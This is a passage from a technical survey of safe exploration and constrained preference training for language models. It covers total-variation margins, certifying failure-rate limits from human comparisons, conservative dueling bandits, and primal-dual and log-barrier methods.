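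A setting can also be a training choice, such as the KL coefficient $\beta$. A very large $\beta$ leaves the policy at the reference, so it is a natural starting point. For the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the expected cost changes as $1/\beta$ increases, at a rate equal to the covariance between cost and reward. If the cost lies between 0 and 1 and the rewards span a range $R$, that covariance is at most $R/4$. But real training stops short of the exact solution, and two runs with the same $\beta$ can end in different policies. Each trial also requires a full training run.

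Finally, a point can be the response distribution itself, whatever weights produce it. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, built safe sets of whole policies in this way for simulated robots. Their algorithm admits a new policy $\pi$ if some policy $\pi'$ already in the safe set satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and $P_n(\pi')$ is the highest expected cost of $\pi'$ under any model of the robot's dynamics that fits the data so far. The distance $D$ has two parts. A different action may cost more in the same state, and it may also lead to different states, after which the rest of the episode could go as badly as possible. This is SafeOpt's rule with a distance between behaviors in place of a distance between parameters, and it comes with a similar theorem.

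As and colleagues say their expansion rule is difficult to evaluate in continuous spaces. Their practical version looks for a policy that stays within the limit even under the most pessimistic of several learned models, without ever listing the safe set. Those models are neural networks that start with random weights, so the algorithm first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for violations. After that, in navigation tasks with camera images, it violated the constraints much less than the comparison methods, though it still violated them sometimes.

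ActSafe assumes that the cost function is known and the dynamics are unknown. When a language model writes a single response, the dynamics are known because adding a word to the text has a fully predictable result, but the cost function is unknown because nobody has a formula for harm. This allows a simpler measure of distance.

### How far a margin reaches

Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt has a cost $c(y)$ between 0, for harmless, and 1, for the worst failure. When the policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the expected cost rises by

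$$\sum_y c(y)\big(\pi'(y)-\pi(y)\big)\;\le\sum_{y:\,\pi'(y)>\pi(y)}\big(\pi'(y)-\pi(y)\big)=D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi')$$

The inequality drops the responses that became less likely, because they can only lower the sum, and replaces the cost of the others with 1. This leaves the total probability gained by the responses that became likelier, which equals the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of responses. Swapping the policies gives the same limit for a fall in cost, and the limit still holds after averaging over prompts. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, regardless of the model's architecture or what the cost measures. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general inequality for bounded functions that gives the same constant once the cost is shifted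 to run from −½ to ½.

With a certified margin of 0.02, any policy within a total variation distance of 0.02 is therefore safe. The rule depends only on this distance, regardless of which responses changed. The earlier candidate whose dangerous response rose from 0.1% to 2% has moved 0.019, so it passes. This is correct because its failure rate can't have risen by more than 0.019. The candidate that opens every answer with a harmless but formerly rare greeting has moved 0.999, so it fails. A less conservative rule would require an assumption about which changes are harmless.

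Developers can estimate this distance without any human judgments, since both policies assign a probability to every sampled response. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write it, for a single token, as half the average of $|\pi'/\pi-1|$ over samples from the old policy. The identity holds for whole responses too, but there the likelihood ratio is a product of hundreds of token ratios, and a few samples can dominate the average. An equivalent form behaves better:

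$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\max(0,\,1-\pi'(y)/\pi(y))\big]$$

Every term now lies between 0 and 1, so with 10,000 independent samples, the true distance exceeds the estimate by more than about 0.012 in at most 5% of cases.

Limiting each token separately is less effective. If two policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every token, one can pair their random draws so that they first disagree at any given token with probability at most $\epsilon$. Over $T$ tokens, the chance of any disagreement is at most $T\epsilon$, which bounds the distance between whole responses. Li and colleagues work through an example with 4,096 tokens and $\epsilon=0.005$. The bound is about 20, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.02 this way, each token could differ by only about 0.000005.

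A distance between weights needs its own constant. Chen and colleagues derive one for decisions made in a sequence, where each step has a safety score between 0 and 1 and a score $t$ steps ahead counts with weight $\gamma^t$:

$$L_V=\frac{M_g}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}$$

$M_g$ is the greatest possible length of the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, the log-probability of an action. The score at step $t$ can depend on all $t+1$ actions so far, so the gradient of its expected value involves a sum of $t+1$ such gradients. These gradients have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so the expected length of their sum is at most $M_g\sqrt{t+1}$. The sum of $\gamma^t M_g\sqrt{t+1}$ over all steps is at most $L_V$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

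Chen and colleagues simulated a test problem with $\gamma=0.85$ and a separate parameter for every action in every state. For such a policy $M_g=\sqrt2$, which makes $L_V$ about 24.3. The starting policy had to meet three constraints, with margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26. The smallest margin sets the certified radius, which is only $0.26/24.3$, or about 0.011. The gradients they measured in their runs were never longer than 0.5, which would allow a radius of $0.26/0.5=0.52$, almost fifty times as large. But gradients could be longer at points they didn't measure, so a search that relied on 0.5 would lose its guarantee.

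The formula is harder to use for language models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that their training normally has no discounting. With $\gamma=1$ such bounds become infinite, so the response length $T$ has to replace $1/(1-\gamma)$. If each response receives a single score between 0 and 1, the argument above gives a constant of at most $M_g\sqrt{T}$, or $20M_g$ for 400 tokens. $M_g$ also has no simple value like $\sqrt2$ for the weights of a transformer.

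A valid Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest part of the safety function, and experiments suggest that this part can be very steep. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and tested them on 80 harmful requests. Each model stayed about as safe as the original within some distance, then its safety dropped almost like a step function. If the refusal rate falls by 0.9 over a distance of 0.05, the constant is at least 18, so a margin of 0.1 certifies a radius of less than 0.006, even if the flat region extends much farther.

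A kernel can supply a distance as well. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, use

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{k(x,x)-2k(x,x')+k(x',x')}$$

for which the RKHS norm bound serves as the Lipschitz constant. Two settings with variance 1 and covariance 0.98 are then 0.2 apart. This spares the developer a separate Lipschitz constant, but the norm bound is no easier to verify, and the kernel must be right about which policies behave alike.

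### What the constraint limits

The simplest constraint is a ceiling on the average failure rate over all prompts. Suppose the ceiling is 1.5%, and a candidate does better than the current policy on most topics but much worse on one:

| Prompts | Share of traffic | Failures, current policy | Failures, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 80% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Programming | 17% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
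| Self-harm | 3% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| All | 100% | 1.03% | 1.09% |

The candidate passes easily, although it fails ten times as often on the prompts where failure matters most. A separate limit for each category, say 3%, would rule it out. SafeOpt-MC and Chen and colleagues' algorithm both allow several constraints, each with its own threshold.

Developers should also measure the distance on each category's own prompts, because an average total variation distance of 0.02 over all traffic is compatible with a distance of 0.67 on the self-harm prompts, if nothing changes elsewhere. Long lists of categories have drawbacks, though. Each category needs enough test prompts, and in the theorem of Chen and colleagues the guaranteed minimum margin shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints.

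A category's average can also miss rare, severe failures. If 4% of prompts get worse by 1.2 on some scale and the others don't change, the average change is only 0.048. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this in general and propose a chance constraint instead of a constraint on the average. For each prompt in a safety dataset, they measure how far the log-probability of a known safe answer has dropped relative to a reference model. The drop may exceed $\tau$ on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the prompts.

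The fraction jumps whenever a prompt crosses $\tau$, so it can't be optimized with gradients. They replace it with a smoother upper bound. In their main experiments, with $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the constraint becomes a limit of 0.005 on the mean loss, with every improvement counted as zero. This is stricter than the chance constraint, and it stops gains on easy prompts from offsetting losses on hard ones, as happened when the candidate in the table passed.

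Another approach is to compare whole distributions of costs. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that a new policy should be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of cost. A developer can give more weight to the upper end of the distribution, moving from the ordinary average toward, for example, the average cost of the worst 1% of responses. Their method made responses more harmless than Safe RLHF did and stayed competitive in helpfulness. But the constraint they train with is weaker than their principle, because it adds up the parts of the distribution where the new policy has lower costs without subtracting those where it has higher ones.

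Focusing on the tail also shortens the steps a search can certify as safe. The average cost of the worst 1% can change by up to 100 times the total variation distance, so a margin of 0.02 allows a distance of only 0.0002. It is often simpler to set the cost to 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the rate of severe failures, and the Lipschitz constant is 1 again. Showing that this rate stays below a very low ceiling still takes many samples.

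Whatever the constraint, the certificate covers only what the measuring instrument records. Peng and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases. An untuned base model scored as partly safe because it repeated its system prompt, which was counted as a refusal. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* uses a judge that is instructed to mark irrelevant or nonsensical answers as safe if they do no harm, so a policy that produced gibberish would pass. Entesari and Fazlyab need no judge because they compute the probability of stored answers, but a model that refuses in different words scores worse even if it is no less safe. Chittepu and colleagues rely on a learned cost model, whose errors directly affect the constraint. Human annotators come closest to measuring harm as intended, but they cost more and sometimes disagree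 with one another.

The threshold can be absolute, such as at most 1% sycophantic answers, or relative to a reference policy, as in Entesari and Fazlyab. A relative threshold removes the need to decide how much harm is acceptable and doesn't penalize a model for prompts that were always difficult. In repeated training, though, the reference has to stay the same across rounds. If each round is compared with the previous one and may add half a percentage point of failures, ten rounds can add five points without breaking the rule.

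### A starting policy with a positive margin

For a language model, the obvious seed is the policy already in use or a supervised fine-tuned model. Neither is safe by default, so the developer has to test the chosen seed on fresh prompts from every constrained category, run it exactly as it will be used, including the system prompt and sampling settings, and evaluate the responses with the instrument specified in the constraint.

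Suppose the ceiling on the failure rate is 2% and 20 of 2,000 responses fail. The observed rate is 1%, and the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 1.45%. The policy therefore qualifies as the seed, with a certified margin of 0.0055, and the first step may move up to that far from it in total variation distance. If 2 of 200 responses fail, the observed rate is still 1%, but the upper end is about 3.1%, so the policy doesn't qualify. SafeOpt's theorem assumes that the seed is safe, so the 5% risk of error in this test adds to the search's failure probability $\delta$.

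Chen and colleagues started from a modified model, with the adapter parameters that act along the safety direction set to 0.5 and the rest set to zero. They put the threshold at 2.25 on a harmlessness scale from 0 to 5, which gave this starting policy a margin of about 0.89 with a standard error of about 0.05. The margin is large relative to its standard error, but it doesn't show whether 2.25 is safe enough. A developer can always produce a positive margin by setting the threshold after seeing the starting policy's score.

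If the intended starting policy fails the test, the developer can first make it safer by fine-tuning it on safe responses or moving its weights toward a safety-tuned checkpoint. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that moving past such a checkpoint in the same direction can improve safety further. A stricter system prompt may be enough. Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA 2's original prompt made several models safer, including versions with nearby weights. The certificate then covers the policy with that prompt, and no longer holds if the prompt is removed. A policy that refuses everything satisfies almost any limit on harmful answers, but it is a poor starting point because it puts nearly all its probability on refusals, so its total variation distance from any useful policy is close to 1.

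Alternatively, the developer can gather the first data where failures do little damage. For the seed, As and colleagues suggest using simulators and existing demonstrations. With a language model, automatic judges or trained annotators could assess the responses before any user sees them. This works only if the constraint protects only users. If it also protects the people who label the responses, showing them a response counts as a trial, so the seed has to be safe for them too.

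## Certifying a constraint from human comparisons

SafeOpt needs a numerical measurement from every trial, such as a drone's tracking error or the share of responses that fail a test. Preference training mostly collects choices between two responses. These choices provide a lot of information about relative quality, but a developer can't use them alone to certify that a policy meets an absolute threshold, and so has to collect another kind of label or change the constraint.

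### What comparisons leave open

Under the Bradley-Terry model, only differences in utility affect the choices. Suppose a response needs a utility of at least 0 to count as safe, and consider two possible sets of true utilities:

| Response | Utility, case 1 | Utility, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.8 |

In both cases, annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 57% of the time. All three responses are safe in case 1 and none are safe in case 2, but we couldn't distinguish the cases however many comparisons we collected. A valid lower confidence bound has to hold in both cases, so it can't certify any of the responses as safe.

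A Gaussian process fitted to comparisons still produces a lower bound, but the prior largely determines where it lies. If two settings have prior mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5, learning the exact difference between their utilities from endless comparisons lowers the standard deviation of each utility only from 1 to 0.87. For close neighbors with a covariance of 0.98, it falls only to 0.995. Comparing many unrelated settings would reduce it further, but only because the prior assumes that their utilities average about zero, and more comparisons won't correct that assumption if it is wrong.

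### Ways to fix the level

The simplest addition is a yes-or-no safety judgment on each response. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trains a cost model on both kinds of feedback, using comparisons to rank behaviors by cost and labels to mark which ones stay within the limit. The share of responses labeled unsafe is the failure rate, so a developer can apply the ceilings from the previous section without a model of preferences. However, the threshold then depends on the annotators' standards, so if annotators become more lenient from one round to the next, the same policy appears safer.

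Safety labels have to be separate from preferences because people sometimes like unsafe behavior. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which combines pairwise preferences with a safety label for each segment of behavior, notes that people may prefer some unsafe segments and dislike some safe ones. Users' approval was also part of what went wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update.

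Ordinal labels extend yes-or-no judgments to several ordered grades, such as "unacceptable", "borderline" and "good". The boundaries between grades fix the level of the utility scale. Annotators could also give numerical ratings. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) used such ratings in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* to model how people's preferences limit acceptable driving. Their method allows violations during learning and requires only the final choice to satisfy the constraint, so it is better suited to a simulator than to live users.

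The developer can keep using comparisons by giving each prompt an anchor, a response written or selected to only just meet the requirement. Annotators then judge whether a new response is safer than the anchor, and the new response passes if it would win at least half of these comparisons. This turns the absolute threshold into a difference, which comparisons can measure. The difficulty is finding a borderline response for every prompt and getting people to agree that it is borderline.

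A constraint relative to a baseline policy takes less work to certify because the baseline can generate a response to any prompt. The constraint might require the new policy's utility to be at most 0.2 below the baseline's. Meeting it only shows that the new policy isn't much worse than the baseline, so if the baseline flatters users, the new policy may too.

### From win rates to utility differences

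If a response wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with an anchor, the inverse of the logistic function gives the difference in utility:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $n$ independent labels, the standard error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. A 95% interval of $\pm w$ therefore needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96/w)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

labels. For an interval of ±0.05, this gives:

| Win rate | Utility difference | Labels needed |
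|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6,100 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 8,200 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 32,000 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 155,000 |

The number of comparisons needed rises because the logistic curve flattens as the win rate approaches 100%. A change of 0.05 in utility moves the win rate by 1.25 percentage points near 50%, but by only 0.24 points near 95%. An anchor that loses almost every comparison therefore makes it hard to measure utility precisely, even though the result looks reassuring.

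Showing that a response is above the threshold takes far fewer labels than measuring by how much. If the observed win rate is 60%, about 70 labels are enough for a one-sided 95% bound to exclude a negative difference, but the certified margin is then too close to zero for SafeOpt to expand from it. The estimated difference is 0.41, and certifying half of it takes about 270 labels. Options near the threshold need the most labels to classify. In the linear problem that Lindner and colleagues studied, the worst-case number of measurements is inversely proportional to the square of the closest option's distance from the boundary, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

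The formula applies to one pair of responses, so averaging wins over many prompts before converting them can give the wrong answer. A terrible response loses only one comparison, no matter how bad it is. Suppose a candidate's utility is 0.5 above the anchor's on 90% of prompts and 6 below it on the rest. The candidate is 0.15 worse on average, but it wins 56% of comparisons, which the formula would convert into an advantage of 0.24.

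A developer can avoid the conversion by constraining the win rate itself. Like a failure rate, the win rate against fixed anchors is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so it differs between two policies by at most their total variation distance. If a policy wins 53% of 10,000 comparisons and the constraint requires 50%, the certified margin is about 0.022. Any policy within that distance of it also meets the constraint, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The win rate doesn't measure how badly a response loses, so severe failures still need their own limit.

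### Sharing comparisons between settings

These counts treat every setting separately. A kernel model can share comparisons between settings, as SafeOpt does with measurements, by modeling the difference in utility, $f(a)-f(b)$, between two settings $a$ and $b$. The kernel for differences follows from the kernel $k$ for utilities:

$$k_{\text{diff}}\big((a,b),(c,d)\big)=k(a,c)-k(a,d)-k(b,c)+k(b,d)$$

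Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved a new confidence bound for this model. For a given pair, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the predicted win probability differs from the true one by at most $\beta s$, where $s$ is the model's uncertainty about the pair and

$$\beta=\frac14\left(B+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\lambda\kappa}}\right)$$

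Here $B$ is the RKHS norm bound, $\lambda$ is a smoothing parameter, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all possible utility differences. If one item in the pair is the anchor, a lower bound above 50% on the probability that the other item is preferred shows that the other item is at least as good.

This bound becomes very wide where the curve is flat. When all utilities are nearly equal, $1/\kappa$ is about 4. When they range from −5 to 5, $1/\kappa$ exceeds 22,000, the square-root term becomes about 74 times as large, and the uncertainty $s$ also grows. A safe search should therefore compare responses of similar quality, which short steps from the current policy tend to produce.

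The bound also requires that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the answers. SafeOpt breaks this condition because each measurement influences the next trial. Kayal and colleagues' algorithm picks all the pairs in a round by their uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the answers, and uses the answers only after the round ends. Preference training could also meet this condition if developers chose the pairs before annotation began. Kayal and colleagues report that an earlier bound from 2024, for an algorithm that chooses pairs adaptively, is wider by a factor that grows with the square root of the information gain.

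Their main theorem concerns regret, the total amount by which the items tried fall short of the best one. It implies that finding a nearly optimal item takes as many comparisons as numerical measurements, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The algorithm had lower regret than its predecessor on artificial functions and on Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also derives a regret bound from preference pairs. These theorems limit the average quality lost during a search, but individual trials can still be unsafe.

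### Conservative dueling bandits

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) combines learning from comparisons with a guarantee relative to a baseline. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly shows a user two items from a set, such as two responses to a prompt, and observes only which one the user prefers. In the paper's version, each set also contains the item that a trusted baseline would have shown.

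Each item's score is its probability of beating the best item $x_t^\star$ available in that round:

$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(f(x_t^\star)-f(x)\big)}$$

The best item scores 0.5, and an item whose utility is lower by 1 scores 0.27. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing. If the algorithm shows $x_i$ and $y_i$ in round $i$ and the baseline's item is $b_i$, the constraint is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\max\{s_i(x_i),s_i(y_i)\}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}s_i(b_i)\qquad\text{for every } t$$

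At every point in the run, adding up the better item's score from each pair must give at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's total score by then.

CLUCB, an older algorithm for numerical rewards, enforces a similar constraint with a direct test. It computes the lowest total reward that its exploratory choices could plausibly have earned, adds the known rewards from rounds when it played the baseline, and explores only if the sum is high enough. Deb and colleagues prove that the same test can fail when the feedback is comparisons, even if the algorithm knows the baseline's utilities exactly.

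In their counterexample, with $\alpha=0.05$, every item's utility has a common part of 0.5 and a variable part of at most 0.24. The common part cancels in every comparison, so the data never rule out that it is zero. An exploratory pair therefore counts for at most 0.24 in the test, while the target rises by at least 0.475 per round. To make up the difference, the algorithm must show the baseline in at least 47.5% of all rounds, however long it runs, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. This caution is unnecessary, since the baseline always picks the worse of the two available items and any pair would have satisfied the constraint. Measuring utilities relative to the baseline's would fix the test, because the common part would cancel there too.

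Deb and colleagues' algorithm for utilities that are linear in an item's features, MaxInP-BC, keeps a safety budget that starts at zero. In each round it does the following:

1. It fits the utilities to past comparisons and discards every item that is confidently worse than another.
2. Among the remaining items, it finds the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain. That uncertainty gives a limit $c$ on how far either item can fall short of the best.
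3. It calculates the pair's guaranteed score, $\tfrac12-\tfrac{c}{4}$. The divisor is 4 because the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds ¼.
4. It adds this score to the budget and subtracts $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's score. If the budget stays at or above zero, it shows the pair.
5. Otherwise it leaves that change out, shows the baseline's item with a partner, and adds $\alpha$ times the baseline's score to the budget.

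Suppose $\alpha=0.05$ and the baseline always scores 0.40, so the required score is 0.38 per round. A pair with $c=0.8$ has a guaranteed score of 0.30, so it uses 0.08 of the budget. Each fallback to the baseline adds 0.02 to the budget, so four fallbacks offset one such pair. Once $c$ has dropped to 0.3, the guaranteed score is 0.425, and exploration also adds to the budget.

In step 5, MaxInP-BC pairs the baseline's item with the remaining item whose difference from it is most uncertain, so that the algorithm keeps learning. Any partner is allowed because the constraint counts only the better item. Showing the baseline's item against itself would also be safe, but the user's choice would be random and provide no information. By the triangle inequality, the chosen comparison has at least half the uncertainty of the pair that the algorithm rejected.

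With probability at least $1-\delta$, the constraint holds in every round, and the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{T}+\Delta_h\Big(\frac{d}{\alpha\,\kappa\,\underline{s}}\Big)^{2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\Delta_h$ is the largest possible utility gap between the baseline and the best item, $\underline{s}$ is the lowest score that gap allows, and the notation hides constants and logarithms. The first term depends on $d$ and $T$ in the same way as for the unconstrained algorithm. The second is the price of caution, and it doesn't grow with the length of the run. It can still be large. Halving $\alpha$ quadruples it, and if utility differences can reach 5 instead of 3, the smaller $\kappa$ alone multiplies it by about 46.

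The algorithm needs only upper and lower limits on the baseline's scores, and a known $\Delta_h$ supplies both. For nonlinear utilities, a second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, works with any online logistic-regression method whose excess prediction loss has a known limit. It accounts for uncertainty over the whole run instead of certifying each pair.

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds each. The safety ratio in the table is the total score of the better displayed items divided by the baseline's total, averaged over the 50 problems:

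| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Unconstrained algorithm, early in the run | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds it spent below the requirement | about 100 | about 190 |
| Conservative algorithm, lowest value | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret of the conservative algorithm, relative to the unconstrained one | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Regret of always choosing the baseline, relative to the conservative algorithm | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

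The conservative algorithms also kept the average ratio above the requirement when the researchers varied the settings. But the researchers had tuned the confidence widths, using only a twentieth of the theoretical width for MaxInP-BC, so the theorem doesn't cover these runs. An average over 50 problems can meet the requirement even if one of them violates it.

### Why this is weaker than keeping every policy safe

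Counting only the better item makes sense for helpfulness, since a user who sees one good answer can ignore the other, but it doesn't work for harm, because the user reads both. The algorithm could show a baseline answer that scores 0.40 next to a dangerous one that scores 0.01, and the pair would pass with a score of 0.40.

The constraint is also cumulative, so good rounds can offset bad ones. In the example above, 1,000 rounds at the baseline's level build up a surplus of 20, and the constraint would then permit 52 consecutive rounds in which both items score close to zero. SafeOpt's guarantee does not allow this, because every setting it tries must be above the threshold.

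The score measures preference relative to the available responses. If every response to a prompt is harmful, the least disliked one still scores 0.5, and if users like flattery, flattering responses score well. Deb and colleagues leave as an open problem a stricter version in which every displayed pair, rather than the running total, must meet the baseline's standard. That would remove the surplus, but a pair containing a dangerous response could still pass.

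### Searches with patients and robots

One version of StageOpt uses comparisons only for usefulness, comparing each setting with just the previous one. It still receives a noisy numerical value for each safety function, which provides the level that comparisons lack. Sui and colleagues tested this version on 30 random combinations of artificial functions over a 25 by 25 grid of settings, with ten safe starting points each and 100 trials per run. It did at least as well as SafeOpt, as it had with numerical feedback. Preference training could similarly use comparisons for helpfulness and counts of failures for safety.

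Comparing each trial with the previous one is convenient, but Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, found that comparing with the best trial so far gave better results and fewer crashes. Their method, CrashPBO, lets users report a crash, which can be a physical failure or a result they strongly dislike. It then adds artificial comparisons in which every crashed setting loses to every successful one.

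CrashPBO reduced crashes from 0.30 to 0.11 per trial on artificial functions where about half of the settings were unsafe. On a Furuta pendulum, 4 of 20 tuning trials failed to swing the pole up, compared with 8 of 20 without crash reports. SafeOpt also had few crashes when its Gaussian process was correctly specified, but it explored so little that it did no better than random search. CrashPBO gives no safety guarantee, and its added comparisons can't produce a certificate because they push crashed settings down the ranking but don't locate the threshold.

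Safety-Aware LineCoSpar does represent a threshold. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) asked users to compare a robot's behaviors and to label each one safe or unsafe. They modeled the probability of a "safe" label as a logistic function of how far the behavior's utility lies above a threshold of 0. Because that threshold is fixed in advance, the labels determine the overall level of utility, which comparisons alone do not.

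The algorithm tries a setting only if its estimated utility minus half a standard deviation is above the threshold. Under the model, a setting that barely passes has a 31% chance of being unsafe. The robot's controller had its own safety filter, so Cosner and colleagues treated unsafe settings as undesirable rather than catastrophic and deliberately chose this loose rule.

They tuned four parameters of that filter on a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. They ran 30 iterations in simulation, 7 in a laboratory and 3 outdoors, trying three settings in each iteration. A cautious setting based on estimated Lipschitz constants kept the simulated robot safe, but the robot made no progress toward its goal. With the learned setting, the robot got through the obstacles, with minor safety violations in simulation.

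Safety-Aware LineCoSpar uses one utility for both performance and safety, which assumes that people always rate unsafe behavior below safe behavior. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that bumps into obstacles in front of its operator, but it fails when a user likes a language model's flattering or dangerously wrong answer.

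## Keeping every training step inside the constraint

Preference training normally follows a gradient, making many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that currently looks best. The usual way to add a constraint is to penalize the policy for violating it and to increase the penalty while the violation lasts. Training this way can pass through many policies that violate the constraint before ending at one that meets it. Chen and colleagues instead try to keep every policy inside the constraint, including those run only to collect data.

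### A price that rises after a violation

Safe RLHF uses an adjustable price. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on harm labels as well as comparisons, so that a cost of 0 marks the border between harmless and harmful. Ideally, no response would ever cost more than 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule about every possible response, so they limited the average cost and solved

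$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $J_R$ is the expected reward, and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

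The penalty weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Researchers call such methods primal-dual because they alternate between updating the policy (the primal variable) and the penalty weight (the dual variable).

Adjusting the penalty weight during training, as Safe RLHF does, worked better than fixing it. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

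But the multiplier $\lambda$ responds late to violations. In the first round $\alpha$ was 0.01, so with $\lambda=1$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ by about 2%. If $\lambda$ has dropped to 0.1 while the cost was below the limit, the same violation raises it by only 0.2%. The algorithm also estimates the cost with a moving average, which adds to the delay.

A simplified example shows what the delay does. Suppose the pull of the reward lowers the constraint margin by 0.2 per update, and a price of 1 exactly cancels that pull. After each update, the price changes by −2 times the previous margin, but never drops below zero:

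| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.24 | 3.20 | 3.66 | 3.25 |
| Margin | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

The penalty weight stays at zero until the constraint margin is negative, and the margin keeps falling until the weight exceeds 1. Five policies in a row violate the constraint.

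Yet the average margin over the ten policies is only −0.03, and many theorems about primal-dual training bound only this average. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) study two methods that learn from human judgments without a reward model. They prove that the average violation approaches zero with enough updates and feedback, but policies that satisfy the constraint can offset ones that violate it. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) adapt DPO to the same constrained problem and remove the need for a cost model. They bound the constraint violation of the policies that training outputs, but this bound doesn't cover the intermediate policies.

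Stronger guarantees require more data. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, compare methods for problems with numerical rewards. A leading method needs a number of samples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward with zero violation on average. Keeping every training policy safe raises this to $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the samples by 64 instead of 16.

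Whether keeping every step inside the constraint is worth the extra effort depends on who sees the intermediate policies. Within a round of Safe RLHF, a cost model scores the responses and no person reads them. Annotators and red-teamers see only the policy that comes out of the round, so a violation corrected before then does them no harm. A temporary violation does matter if people judge the responses at every update, or if training stops before it is corrected.

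A developer can also set a stricter limit than the real one. Dai and colleagues required an average cost of at most −3 instead of 0 in their second and third rounds. This buffer makes violations less likely, but the method has no rule for how large it has to be.

### A barrier that acts before the boundary

A logarithmic barrier makes the price depend on how close the policy is to the boundary, so it rises before any violation. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one in an algorithm called LB-SGD. For $m$ constraints with margins $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ and helpfulness $V_r$, the objective is

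$$B_\eta(\theta)=V_r(\theta)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\alpha_i(\theta)$$

The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, so a policy near the boundary scores badly however helpful it is. The gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla B_\eta=\nabla V_r+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\eta}{\alpha_i}\,\nabla\alpha_i$$

The factor $\eta/\alpha_i$ acts as the multiplier $\lambda$. With $\eta=0.05$, it rises from 0.06 at a margin of 0.89 to 1 at a margin of 0.05 and 5 at a margin of 0.01.

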